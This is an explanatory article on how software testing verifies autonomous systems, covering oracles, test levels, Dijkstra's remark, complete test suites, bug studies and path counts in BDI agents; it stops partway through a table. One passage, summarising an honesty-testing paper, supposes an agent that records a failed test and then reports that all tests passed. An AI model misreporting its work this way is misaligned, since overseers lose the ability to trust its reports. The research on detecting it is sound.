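# Software testing as a way to verify autonomous systems: what it can and cannot establish

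## What is software testing, and how is it used to verify an autonomous system?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs, observing what it does and judging whether its behaviour is acceptable. Engineers test nearly all software this way. They also rely on testing for autonomous systems, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer, which choose their own actions in an environment without step-by-step human control. According to *System-level verification*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, developers would predominantly use testing, in the real world or in simulation, to show that a whole system meets its safety requirements.

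Suppose a small delivery robot has to cross a street, and its developers require it to leave the kerb only if the nearest car is at least eight seconds away. A tester puts the robot at a crossing without traffic lights, gives it an address on the far side, and sends a car towards it from 40 metres away at 10 metres per second, so the car will arrive in four seconds. The robot waits for the car to pass, then crosses.

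That single run is an execution, and the recorded sequence of its steps (sensor readings, the robot's estimate of the car's speed, the decision to wait, the commands to the wheels) is a trace. Testers use the term oracle for whatever decides whether the behaviour was acceptable, which can be a rule, a program, a person or a model. Here the oracle is a short program that finds the moment in the trace when the wheels left the kerb and calculates how many seconds away the nearest car was. The car was more than eight seconds away, so the verdict is a pass. A test case consists of the situation and the means of judging the response.

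Even this oracle can be wrong. If the program takes the car's position from the robot's own sensors, it will pass a robot that never detected the car. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey on agents that run on large language models (the text-generating networks behind chatbots), treats checking the oracle as part of testing, because a faulty oracle can reject valid behaviour or miss a defect. The survey adds that the evidence must come from the run being judged, which is easy to arrange at a street crossing but harder when one agent delegates work to another and receives only a report.

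The crossing test is an example of verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements. Validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. A delivery robot that never leaves the kerb would satisfy the eight-second rule but deliver nothing. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from aviation, in which an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft, unless the specification also states how much traffic it has to handle. Testing against the original requirement would not expose the mistake, because the system meets that requirement.

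### Levels of testing

Testers work at several levels, and the crossing test sits near the top.

- **Unit testing** runs one piece of code alone. The function that computes a car's arrival time should return four seconds when it receives 40 metres and 10 metres per second.
- **Integration testing** runs several pieces together. It can reveal that the vision software reports speed in kilometres per hour while the route planner reads the number as metres per second, though each piece passes its own unit tests.
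- **System testing** runs the complete robot, as at the crossing, against the requirements for the whole.
- **Acceptance testing** lets the customer decide whether to take the product. A courier company might run the robot for a week on its own streets and compare the results with the contract.

Testers can also choose whether to use the code when designing tests. In black-box testing they ignore the code and work from the requirement, so they might try cars at 7.9 and 8.1 seconds, just either side of the limit. In white-box testing they read the code and pick inputs that exercise particular parts of it. If they find an instruction for losing the satellite signal halfway across the road, they can build a test that forces the robot to execute it. But if the developers forgot to write such an instruction, reading the code won't reveal the omission, and someone will notice it only by thinking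 about what can happen on a street.

Tests at the higher levels take more time and money. A computer can run thousands of unit tests in the time a robot takes to cross a street. Fisher and colleagues report that track tests in the railway industry are so expensive that developers try to run as few as possible.

### What autonomy changes

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous system. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) compared definitions from 45 papers, a focus group of eight people and interviews with five practitioners. These sources broadly agreed that an autonomous system performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision. Some practitioners wanted to reserve the term for systems that keep learning by themselves, while others would include systems that follow fixed rules. The paper uses a broad definition that covers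 both kinds, and includes purely digital systems as well as physical ones.

For a tester, the most important feature of an autonomous system is that it chooses its own actions, so its decisions need testing. With a remote-controlled robot, the operator makes the decisions, and the tester only needs to check that the robot transmits a usable picture and obeys commands. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021), which covers robots for nuclear, offshore and space sites, concludes that greater autonomy calls for much stronger verification because there is no human to fall back on when a decision is difficult.

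The human operator also used to meet many requirements that nobody wrote down. Aviation rules rely on trained pilots to behave professionally, but no system requirement defines what that means. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, but, as Fisher and colleagues point out in their 2020 framework, software has to be designed to treat this as a fault. For the delivery robot, somebody has to think to specify that it must not wait on a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs. Until they do, a tester has no requirement to test against.

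The environment also reacts to the robot. If the robot edges forward, a driver may brake, which changes what the robot has to deal with next. So the tester can set the starting situation but, unlike with a program that sorts a list, cannot write out the whole input in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the same loop in software agents, which act, observe how the action changed the environment, and act again, for dozens or even hundreds of steps.

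A system's history matters for the same reason. An agent that misreads an instruction at its first step can carry the error through every later step, and the damage may show only at the end. Huo and colleagues therefore want testers to judge the whole trace as well as the final output. A robot that wrongly marks a side street as blocked in the morning may choose a worse crossing in the afternoon, and testers will never see this if they restart the robot before every test. If the robot also learns while in service, the same situation can produce different behaviour a month later.

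A neural network that recognises pedestrians learns its behaviour from training examples. Its code consists of arithmetic, and no line specifies what a pedestrian looks like, so a white-box tester has no instruction to compare with the requirement. Song and colleagues conclude that unit testing, component testing and code review are inadequate to ensure the quality of systems with learned components. They drew this conclusion from the literature and from a small group of practitioners, recruited partly through their own network, and did not measure how many faults each method catches. Unit tests would still catch a wrong calculation of arrival time, but they would provide little evidence of whether the network can recognise a child in a raincoat.

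### Strengths and weaknesses

The 2020 framework by Fisher and colleagues contains a short assessment of how testing can contribute to certifying an autonomous system. Certification is an independent body's decision that the system complies with regulations. The framework also covers several other methods, two of which recur throughout the subject.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automated checking to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. For the delivery robot, a program called a model checker could explore every state that a model of the crossing logic can reach, and either confirm that the model obeys the eight-second rule or return a sequence of steps that breaks it.

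Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, checks the current run against a formal requirement while the system operates. A monitor on the robot could trigger an emergency stop as soon as it detected a violation of the eight-second rule, but the stop would come too late if the violation were itself the accident.

The paper describes testing as always consisting of observing "a sample of executions" and giving a verdict on them. Most of the strengths and weaknesses the paper lists follow from this.

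One advantage of testing is that it suits agile development, in which programmers work in short cycles and test as they build. A company can, for example, rerun the crossing tests every night on whatever the programmers changed that day. The paper says that testing can be very efficient but gives no figure. Two kinds of measurement help testers make the sample as complete as they can. Coverage analysis applies a coverage criterion, a rule that defines when a set of tests has exercised enough of the program or its situations. One such rule is that every instruction must run at least once. Reliability measures estimate how often the system fails. A failure rate is meaningful only under a stated operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets in real use, because a robot that does well in a quiet suburb may do badly outside a railway station.

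The list of weaknesses is longer. Testing does not cover every possible execution. Deciding what to test, and how much, is difficult. It takes a deep understanding of the system, and the range of things an autonomous agent might do can be vast. Test cases are expensive to design and may no longer work after the system changes. If the robot gets a new sensor, an oracle that reads the old sensor's data will need rewriting before anyone can use it for regression testing (checking whether a change to the system has broken something that worked before). Fisher and colleagues also hold that testing can verify, in part, the presence of desirable behaviour but can never verify the absence of undesirable behaviour, a limit that follows from logic.

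Their last objection is that testing needs a complete, executable system and so comes late, whereas formal methods can analyse an early or partial design. This seems too strong, because they also list unit testing among the levels of testing, and a programmer can test the arrival-time function before anyone has built the robot. The objection does hold for system testing, where many of the difficulties of autonomy appear. By the time the complete robot is ready to cross a street, a mistake in its basic design will be expensive to correct.

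This review is by specialists, several of whom work on formal methods. It gives reasons and references but no comparison of results, which might have been useful. It still describes testing as a useful complement to formal methods, particularly when automated, and finds that no single method is enough for certification.

### Reactions, rules and principles

How far testing reaches also depends on the kind of decision. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers.

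The reactions layer handles low-level control in response to the surroundings, as an aircraft's autopilot does when it holds a course. On the delivery robot, this layer keeps the wheels straight and brakes for obstacles. The rules layer follows explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air or the robot's eight-second rule. The principles layer is for exceptional situations in which no rule applies or following the rule would do harm. Pilots call the human counterpart of this layer airmanship. In the paper's example, a drone that is about to crash should warn air traffic control and break through a virtual boundary around an unpopulated area rather than respect the boundary and come down on a populated one. The paper describes the principles layer of a robot vacuum cleaner as trivial, and predicts that automated trading systems will do without one because trading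 is so fast.

Industry commonly tests reactions and rules. For the principles layer, the authors wrote in 2020 that they were "not aware of proposals" for testing at all. Where a system has no explicit ethical reasoning to verify, the same paper recommends assessing it in scenarios (described courses of events) designed to call for ethically appropriate behaviour. The paper therefore outlines the idea, but the authors had not seen a worked-out method.

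*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), a paper on machines that make ethical decisions, describes an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate. A machine and an ethicist are given the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. This tests which choice the machine names, but not whether a vehicle would act on that choice in traffic. The result also depends on which ethicist takes part.

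Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a driving system in simulation. They accept that there are no universal moral principles to judge the car's behaviour against, so they use four that they consider widely shared: treat people equally, put human life before animal life, keep casualties low, and consider who is obeying the traffic rules. They turn each principle into a relation that the car's behaviour should satisfy. For equal treatment, the tester changes only a pedestrian's age or gender, runs the situation again and expects the car to behave the same way. In one of their illustrations, with the car moving too fast to avoid a collision, it tended to spare an adult in front of it and hit a child in the next lane. In another, it hit a pedestrian and spared a boar.

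This is weak evidence about the car's morals, because the driving system was the one built into the simulator and may contain no moral reasoning. A car that chose its lane for some other reason could have left the same traces. The principles are also open to dispute. To support the one on traffic rules, the paper cites a survey in which 86% of respondents would drive straight on and hit a girl crossing on red, and 14% would swerve and hit an elderly woman crossing on green. The two pedestrians differ in age as well as in whether they obey the lights, and one of the choices requires a swerve, so the survey cannot show which difference influenced the respondents. More generally, a principle that testers have turned into a fixed relation works much like a rule, but the principles layer exists for situations that the rules do not cover.

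*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests of whether software agents report faithfully. It defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the agent's own judgement at the time, in a setting where the agent is supposed to report faithfully. Suppose an agent runs a set of tests, notes in its recorded reasoning that one failed, and then reports that all passed. This is an honesty bug if the recorded reasoning reflects the agent's judgement. Without the record, the report would still be false, but the paper would treat the verdict on honesty as inconclusive, since the agent may simply have been mistaken. This is a vision paper that sets out definitions and a research programme, and it has no test results yet.

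## What does a failed test establish, and what does a passed one?

The eight-second rule is the claim that the delivery robot does not set off too early in any execution, so a single early start proves it false. The claim could still be false after a thousand executions in which the robot waits properly, because the robot might set off too early at the next street or when the next car comes.

By contrast, a single passed test is enough to establish that the robot can do something. If it has crossed a four-lane road in the rain once, it can do so, although it may fail nine times out of ten. Logicians call this an existential claim, meaning that at least one case exists. A demonstration video supports only this kind of claim, while most safety requirements are universal claims, which cover all cases.

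A failed test shows that at least one of three assumptions is false: that the robot meets the requirement, that the oracle applies the requirement correctly, or that the test setting works as it should. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which presents a tool for generating dangerous driving situations in a simulator, reports a case in which a simulated car ran into a building. The driving software had been steering further and further left to get back on its path, and the simulator had failed to apply its commands properly. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a study of small drones, traced three false alarms to missing logic in the testing tool's decision tree. Testers therefore have to diagnose a failure before attributing it to the robot.

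A failure does not have to be reproducible to disprove a claim that the system never fails in that way. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* that the same test case could give different results on different runs because of noise in the environment and in message timing. A failure that occurs only once is much harder to fix, so their tool logs every message in the run to let engineers replay the failure where the system allows it.

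### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The notes are dated August 1969, and 1970 is the year of the second edition. The same sentence appears in *Structured programming*, a short working paper that Dijkstra also dated August 1969. At a NATO conference on software engineering (1969) in Rome that October, he said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Many readers know the remark from a 1972 book, but the version of the notes printed there mentions that Dijkstra had already distributed them privately.

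In the notes, the remark follows from an argument about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

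People who quote the remark tend to leave out its condition. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration is impossible as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, and his remedy was to take its internal structure into account. He also pointed out how good the parts of a large program need to be. If each of N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly p^N. A robot with 200 components, each 99% likely to be correct, would then have about a 13% chance of being correct throughout. (This treats the components as independent, which real ones seldom are.)

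Others at the NATO conference gave testing a larger role. Alan Perlis thought that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the problem, and that the difficulty was finding the right ones. Tony Hoare accepted that exhaustive testing and sampling were both futile as demonstrations, but suggested that tests could establish the base cases of a proof, which an inductive argument would extend to all data. Another participant, Lucas, described an error in a PL/I compiler that its writers and the product tests had missed but a proof revealed.

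### Safety and liveness

What a failed test establishes also depends on the kind of requirement. Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite trace is enough to show a violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The eight-second rule is a safety property, and so are the rules that Hutchison and colleagues monitored in their tests, such as the rule that a robot must not move while its emergency stop is on. The "bad" event doesn't have to be dangerous, so "the robot never plays music" is also a safety property.

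A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a robot with a parcel to deliver eventually crosses the street. If the robot is still on the kerb after an hour, the test has not refuted the requirement, because the robot might cross later. The same is true after a day or a year. If the robot does cross, that run has met the requirement, but other runs might not.

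Testers avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "The robot crosses within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a ten-minute trace without a crossing violates it. But someone has to choose and justify the deadline. On a busy road, ten minutes may pass without an eight-second gap, and a robot that behaved perfectly would fail the test. Measuring the deadline from the first adequate gap would be better.

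A tester can refute a liveness property that has no deadline in one case, when a deterministic system and its environment return to exactly an earlier state before the required event has happened, because they will then repeat the same loop forever. Model checkers use this, but a real street never returns to exactly the same state.

### Testing every input

The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out two exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. Tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, and a tester can try every input to a function that has a finite set of them. The first exception is unreliable for an autonomous system because it assumes that the same input always leads to the same execution. Trying every input is sound in principle, but the number of inputs grows quickly.

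| Inputs | Number of cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit numbers | 2^16 = 65,536 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| One 32-bit number | 2^32, about 4.3 billion | About 4 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16 | About 7 months |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | About 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

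At this speed, a thousand machines could now test every input to the multiplier in Dijkstra's example in about five hours, and every pair of 32-bit numbers in seven months. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would still take a million machines about 10^16 years, several hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

Some parts of a robot are small enough to test completely. Suppose the function that decides whether a car is far enough away receives the distance in whole centimetres, up to 100 metres, and the speed in whole centimetres per second, up to 30 metres per second. That gives about 30 million combinations, which a computer could test in a moment. If the function is deterministic and keeps no memory, and the oracle is correct, passing all of them proves that the function is correct on that machine. If an engineer then changes the function to use the last five readings, to smooth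 out sensor errors, there are about 2 × 10^37 combinations, and exhaustive testing is again infeasible.

### Complete test suites

The smoothed function has states, meaning that its response to a reading depends on what came before. A finite set of tests can sometimes prove even such a system correct. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) defines a test suite as complete if, under certain hypotheses, every correct implementation passes all the tests and every faulty implementation fails at least one. A typical hypothesis is that the implementation has no more than a given number of states.

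Chow's W-method is a well-known way to build such a suite, and a simplified crossing controller illustrates how it works. The controller has two states, waiting and crossing, and receives three kinds of event: a car less than eight seconds away (C), a gap in the traffic (G) and arrival at the far kerb (F). A waiting robot sets off on G and stays put on C or F. A crossing robot keeps driving on C or G, but stops and returns to the waiting state on F.

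The tester needs an event that distinguishes the two states. C does this, because a waiting robot stays put and a crossing robot drives on. The tester then tries each event in each state, following it with a C to check that the controller is in the correct state. Dropping the sequences that are only the beginnings of others leaves five tests, each starting from a reset: CC, FC, GCC, GGC and GFC. If the real controller is deterministic and has no more than two states, passing these five tests proves that it behaves as specified on every sequence of events, however long.

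Suppose a programmer makes the robot wait for two cars and then drive out in front of the third. This controller passes all five tests, since none of them sends three cars in a row to a waiting robot. It has four states, so the hypothesis was false and the guarantee never applied. Allowing for extra states requires longer sequences, and with three kinds of event, each extra state triples the number of tests. One extra state takes 15 tests, which include CCC and would catch this fault. Ten extra states take 295,245 tests, or about 205 days of testing at a minute each.

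Eder and colleagues want to use complete suites on controllers such as that of an autonomous freight train. The train's position and speed are real numbers, so the tester can't list every input and instead groups them into classes that the controller should treat alike. The controller may accelerate while the train's predicted stopping point is more than 200 metres short of its destination. Within that distance it may not accelerate, and it must brake once the predicted stopping point reaches the destination. Each class becomes a single event, as in the crossing example. The tester generates a complete suite for the simplified machine and then picks a concrete position and speed to represent each class.

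This method needs a further hypothesis about how the programmer may have got the conditions and outputs wrong. A black-box tester has to take such hypotheses on trust. But developers of safety-critical software have to make the source code available for analysis, so Eder and colleagues propose to check the hypotheses by static analysis, which examines code without running it. They argue that, with the hypotheses checked, a complete suite with no failures proves the software correct. This seems right, and it is consistent with Dijkstra, because the tester no longer treats the software as a black box. In their position paper, they make this claim for individual software modules. For the whole train, they propose scenario tests instead, with a coverage criterion to judge whether there have been enough.

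It is hard to see how anyone could justify the hypotheses for learned components. An engineer can find the 200-metre condition in the train's code and see that 250 and 251 metres lead to the same branch. The delivery robot's pedestrian detector has no such condition for an engineer to find. Two photographs of the same child may look alike to the tester and still produce different outputs, so testing one proves nothing about the other.

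A limit on the number of states is no easier to find for a learned component with memory. The number is finite, but a single kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 states. A practical test suite would require a far smaller limit and a reason to believe it, which training does not provide. If the robot keeps learning in service, a limit that was correct during testing may be wrong a month later.

Testing a nondeterministic system requires another hypothesis, that the tester has repeated each test often enough to see every response the system can give. A tester can hardly confirm this with a few more repetitions when the system is a software agent whose language model generates words partly at random.

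### Faults that testing has found

For most autonomous systems, then, passed tests will not amount to a proof. Failed tests have nevertheless exposed a great many faults.

Hutchison and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested 17 robots, vehicles and robotics libraries over five years and found hundreds of bugs. Their tool intercepts the messages that a robot's components send each other and replaces some of the values with exceptional ones, such as infinity or "not a number" (the code for an undefined result). It checks for crashes, unresponsive components and violations of safety rules.

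They analysed more than 150 of the bugs, from 11 projects. About 69% showed up as a crash or a component that hung. This share probably reflects the oracles as much as the robots, because some of the systems had no safety specification, and for those the tool could recognise little besides crashes and hangs. In one system that did have a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without any crash or hang.

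Many of the bugs were easy to trigger, and 42% needed only one bad value in one field of one message. Others depended on the state of the system. One robotic vehicle could break its speed limit in reverse, because the software compared the speed with the limit without first removing the minus sign. Of the 133 bugs that the researchers could classify this way, 74 appeared only if further messages put the system in the right state beforehand or kept it running until the effect became visible. The paper does not compare its method with other kinds of testing, so it cannot show how many of these bugs ordinary tests would have caught.

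*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* does include a comparison of this sort. The researchers froze a copy of a drone system's code in January 2024 and ran their tool on it in July 2025. The tool found seven failures in how the system switches between states and flight modes, and one in the autopilot. By then the developers had added 889 changes to the stable version. The researchers found two issue reports and four key changes among these that dealt with faults in switching. The tool therefore compared well with 18 months of normal development, although this is only one system, and its developers had much to do besides look for this kind of fault.

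Testers of self-driving software mostly work in simulation. *DriveFuzz* reports 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three more in the simulator. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, look for near misses in simulated drives and then test small variations of them. They exposed 128.70% more failures than random testing and 38.09% more than an existing tool for predicting failures. These percentages don't show how many more bugs they found, because a failure is an instance of bad behaviour, and a single bug, such as a mistake in the steering code, can cause a hundred crashes.

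Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. They collected the bugs from fixes that developers had merged into the code, so some may have been found by testing and others by code review or user complaints. Incorrectly implemented algorithms caused 139 of them, and incorrect configuration caused 136. Of the 499 bugs, 140 directly affected how the car drove, and 90 of these affected the planning component, which calculates the car's path. Testing can in principle reveal bugs like these, but it would not have revealed the 49 errors in manuals, code comments and other documentation, because they don't affect how the software runs.

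### What testing covers that a model leaves out

Even if a model checker has confirmed the eight-second rule, the robot can still break it because of something the model leaves out.

The compiler, which translates the programmers' code into instructions for the processor, is an obvious candidate. A proof about the source code assumes that this translation is correct. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 40 bugs, three of them duplicates, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, including some in its optimising compilers. A delivery robot is unlikely to depend on V8, but if such heavily used compilers contain faults, the robot's compiler may well contain some too.

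A model of the driving logic would normally leave out drivers (the programs that connect software to hardware), sensor calibration, and the process of building and installing the software. Garcia and colleagues found 18 bugs in hardware drivers, 22 in sensor calibration, and 81 that prevented the software from being built or installed. In Autoware, the build and installation bugs came largely from changes to other software that it relies on, such as new releases of its robotics framework. The model would normally leave out the processor too, although, as Dijkstra observed, confidence in a computer's output begins with the belief that the hardware works.

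Hutchison and colleagues cite the crash of the ExoMars lander, which probably happened because its programmers didn't allow for timing inconsistencies between its sensors. The software calculated that the lander was on the ground when it was still several kilometres above Mars, and the crash cost $350 million in equipment and time. Engineers can include timing in a model, but only if they think to do so.

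Testing the finished robot on a street exercises the compiled code, the processor, the drivers and the delays between sensors together, whether or not anyone has thought about them. If the robot passes, they have worked together at least once, which a proof about the crossing logic cannot show. Testing in a simulator loses part of this advantage, because a simulated camera needs no driver and simulated wheels slip only if somebody programs them to.

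## How many different ways can an autonomous agent behave?

A street test exercises the whole robot at once but covers only one of its possible courses of action. The number of possible courses depends on how the robot makes decisions. Researchers can work out this number for one well-known design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because the programmer writes every plan in advance.

A BDI agent's beliefs are the data it holds about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are the goals it has to achieve, and its intentions are the plans it is currently carrying out. Each plan has a goal, a context condition that determines when the agent may use the plan, and a list of steps. A step is either an action, such as opening a hatch, or a sub-goal, for which the agent has to choose another plan.

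Suppose the delivery robot works this way and has the goal of delivering a parcel. One plan is to take the parcel to the customer's door if the robot believes the customer is at home. Another is to take it to a parcel locker if a box is free. Both plans include the sub-goal of crossing the street, which the robot can achieve at a traffic light or by waiting for a gap in traffic.

When the robot receives a goal, it looks up the plans for that goal, discards those whose context conditions are false, picks one of the rest and carries out its steps in order. If a step fails, the plan fails, and the robot tries another plan for the same goal. This is called failure handling. The robot checks the context conditions again before choosing another plan, because the situation may have changed. All the boxes may have been full when the robot set out, but one may be free by the time it gives up on the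 doorbell. The goal fails only when the robot has no usable untried plan.

### Counting the paths

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) examines the common intuition that agents are hard to test. It represents an agent's goals and plans as a goal-plan tree. A goal's children are the plans that could achieve it, and one of them has to succeed. A plan's children are its sub-goals, and the agent has to achieve all of them. A path is one complete way of working through the tree, including which plans the agent tries, in what order, and which actions succeed or fail.

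They measure testability by the number of paths. Covering every path requires at least one test for each, so the more paths an agent has, the harder it is to test.

The crossing sub-goal is small enough to count by hand. It has two plans, and for simplicity each consists of a single action. There are four successful paths: the robot may cross at the light, cross in a gap, fail at the light and then cross in a gap, or fail to find a gap and then cross at the light. It may also fail at both, in either order, which makes two failed paths.

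Now take a plan one level up, with two such sub-goals and an action before, between and after them. The plan succeeds if both sub-goals do, which can happen in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any of its five steps:

- at the first action, in 1 way
- at the first sub-goal, in 2 ways
- at the middle action, in 4 ways, one for each way in which the first sub-goal can succeed
- at the second sub-goal, in 4 × 2 = 8 ways
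- at the last action, in 4 × 4 = 16 ways.

This gives 31 failed paths for the plan. The goal above it has two plans like this. The goal succeeds if the first plan the agent tries succeeds (2 × 16 = 32 ways), or if the first fails and the second succeeds (2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways), so there are 1,024 successful paths. It fails if both plans fail, in either order, which gives 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 failed paths.

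Winikoff and Cranefield derive general equations for a regular tree, in which every goal has j usable plans, every plan above the bottom level has k sub-goals, and there are ℓ actions in each slot before, between and after the sub-goals. Let S and F stand for the numbers of successful and failed paths, g for a goal, p for one of its plans, and h for one of that plan's sub-goals. Then:

- S(g) = j·S(p) + j(j−1)·F(p)·S(p) + … + j!·F(p)^(j−1)·S(p)
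- F(g) = j!·F(p)^j
- S(p) = S(h)^k
- F(p) = ℓ + (F(h) + ℓ·S(h)) × (1 + S(h) + … + S(h)^(k−1))

The terms of the first equation cover the cases where the agent succeeds with the first plan it tries, with the second, and so on to the last. The factor j! in the second equation is the number of orders in which the agent can try all j plans. A plan at the bottom of the tree has no sub-goals, so S(p) = 1 and F(p) = ℓ.

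The table gives the results for j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1. Depth is the number of layers of goals. The columns without failure handling describe an agent that gives up on a goal as soon as the first plan fails.

| Depth | Successful paths, no failure handling | Failed paths, no failure handling | Successful paths, with failure handling | Failed paths, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
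| 2 | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 614 | about 6.33 × 10^12 | about 1.82 × 10^13 |

The tree of depth 3 is still a small program, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures executes only 13 of the actions. Without failure handling, a tester who spent a minute on each path could cover all 742 in a little over 12 hours. With failure handling, covering every path at the same rate would take about 47 million years, or nearly 800 years in a simulator that completed a thousand tests a second. Winikoff and Cranefield expected the number of paths to grow with the size of the tree, but the effect of failure handling surprised them.

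To check that the equations describe real software, the researchers built two very small trees in JACK, a commercial-strength platform for BDI agents, and ran the program through every combination of choices and failures. The trees produced 6 and 162 traces, as the model predicted.

A plan can also set the same goal that it serves, which creates a loop. The number of paths is then infinite unless the tester limits their length. Even a goal with two tiny plans, one of which performs an action and then sets the same goal again, has about 3.8 × 10^13 successful paths of up to 62 actions.

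### More paths but fewer failures

Failed paths outnumber successful ones by almost three to one in the small tree with failure handling. The agent may still usually succeed, because the paths are not equally likely. The count includes each path once, whether six actions fail on it or none do.

Winikoff and Cranefield therefore calculate the probability of failure separately. They use a larger tree, with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, and give every action a 5% chance of failing. At depth 3, an agent without failure handling fails to achieve its top goal 72% of the time, because it has to complete 25 actions in a row and the chance of doing so is 0.95^25, or about 0.28. With failure handling, it fails 0.81% of the time. Adding another layer of goals raises the failure rate to 98% without failure handling, but only to 0.86% with it.

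Failure handling, which makes the agent so hard to test exhaustively, also makes it much more likely to achieve its goal. The benefit is smaller for the tree with two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, where the equations give a failure probability of about 49% without failure handling and 3.2% with it.

These probabilities assume that actions fail independently. On a real street, heavy snow might block both the traffic-light crossing and the gap crossing, and a second plan would then help much less. The paper does consider one way alternatives can run out. If the agent has a 5% chance of finding no applicable plan each time it looks for one, the failure probability at depth 3 rises from 0.81% to 12.8%.

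Testers can leave out the paths on which implausibly many actions fail, but a larger tree can still have too many paths left to test. In the two-by-two tree of depth 2, only 426 of the 2,946 paths involve two failures or fewer. The three-by-three tree of depth 3 still has about 8.7 × 10^47 successful paths on which no more than a tenth of the actions fail.

Failure in this sense also differs from failing a test. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green, so its execution is successful but dangerous. Conversely, an agent trying to route cars across a key bridge should fail if an accident has blocked it. Testers therefore have to judge both successful and failed executions. Failed executions are rare, so they are harder to obtain by simply running the agent. Testers can avoid that difficulty by making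 actions fail on command, as the researchers did in JACK, but this does not reduce the number of paths.

### A real workflow and conventional programs

Real agents do not have perfectly regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also applied their analysis to a workflow system at the car maker Daimler that used BDI agents to run a business process. The system's published goal-plan tree has 57 goals. Without failure handling, the tree has 294,912 successful paths. With failure handling and one action in each plan, it has about 9.66 × 10^11 successful paths and 6.27 × 10^11 failed paths. With four actions in each plan, these figures rise to about 2.98 × 10^20 successful paths and 9.69 × 10^20 failed paths.

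The researchers worked from the diagram and could not run the system. They regard their figures as lower bounds, because the real plans contain decisions of their own and are not simple lists of actions. But the figures could also be too high, because the calculation assumes the agent can try every plan under a goal after the others have failed, and context conditions may rule some of them out. If one plan requires a customer to be at home and another requires the customer to be out, the agent will seldom try both.

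Daimler's developers defined ten scenarios for testing their prototype. They reported that finding context conditions that worked in all ten was one of the big challenges of the test phase. Their experience supports the view that such systems are hard to test, but it comes from one project, and they did not attribute the difficulty to the number of paths.

Winikoff and Cranefield compared BDI agents with conventional programs without loops, built from statements that run in sequence and "if" statements that choose between two branches. A conventional program of this kind with 62 statements can have at most 6,973,568,802 paths, and the BDI agent with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many. Most of these conventional programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. With seven statements, for instance, the maximum is 12 paths, but only 32 of the 8,448 possible programs reach it, and the mean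 is about 4.4.

In this comparison, the BDI agent can recover from failure but the conventional program cannot. Without failure handling, the same BDI agent has only 742 paths, far below the conventional maximum, so choosing between plans does not by itself explain the difference. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, made the comparison fairer by allowing the conventional program exception handlers (code that runs when something goes wrong), and found that BDI agents still had more paths.

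### Covering branches instead of paths

Covering every path is very demanding. Winikoff also calculated how many tests it takes to cover every branch, meaning that each possible step from one point in the program to the next occurs in at least one test. For the delivery robot, some test must include a failure at the traffic light followed by an attempt to cross in a gap, but testers do not need to repeat this for every combination of earlier events. One long run can also cover many branches.

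For the small tree, the number of tests falls from about 2.5 × 10^13 to 141. The table shows the four trees he analysed. The last column gives the most tests a conventional program of the same size could need if about 1% of its statements are exception handlers. Studies of object-oriented programs have found this share to be between 0.25% and 1%.

| Plans per goal | Sub-goals per plan | Depth | Actions | Successful paths | Tests to cover every branch | Tests for a conventional program |
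|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 6.33 × 10^12 | 141 | 122 |
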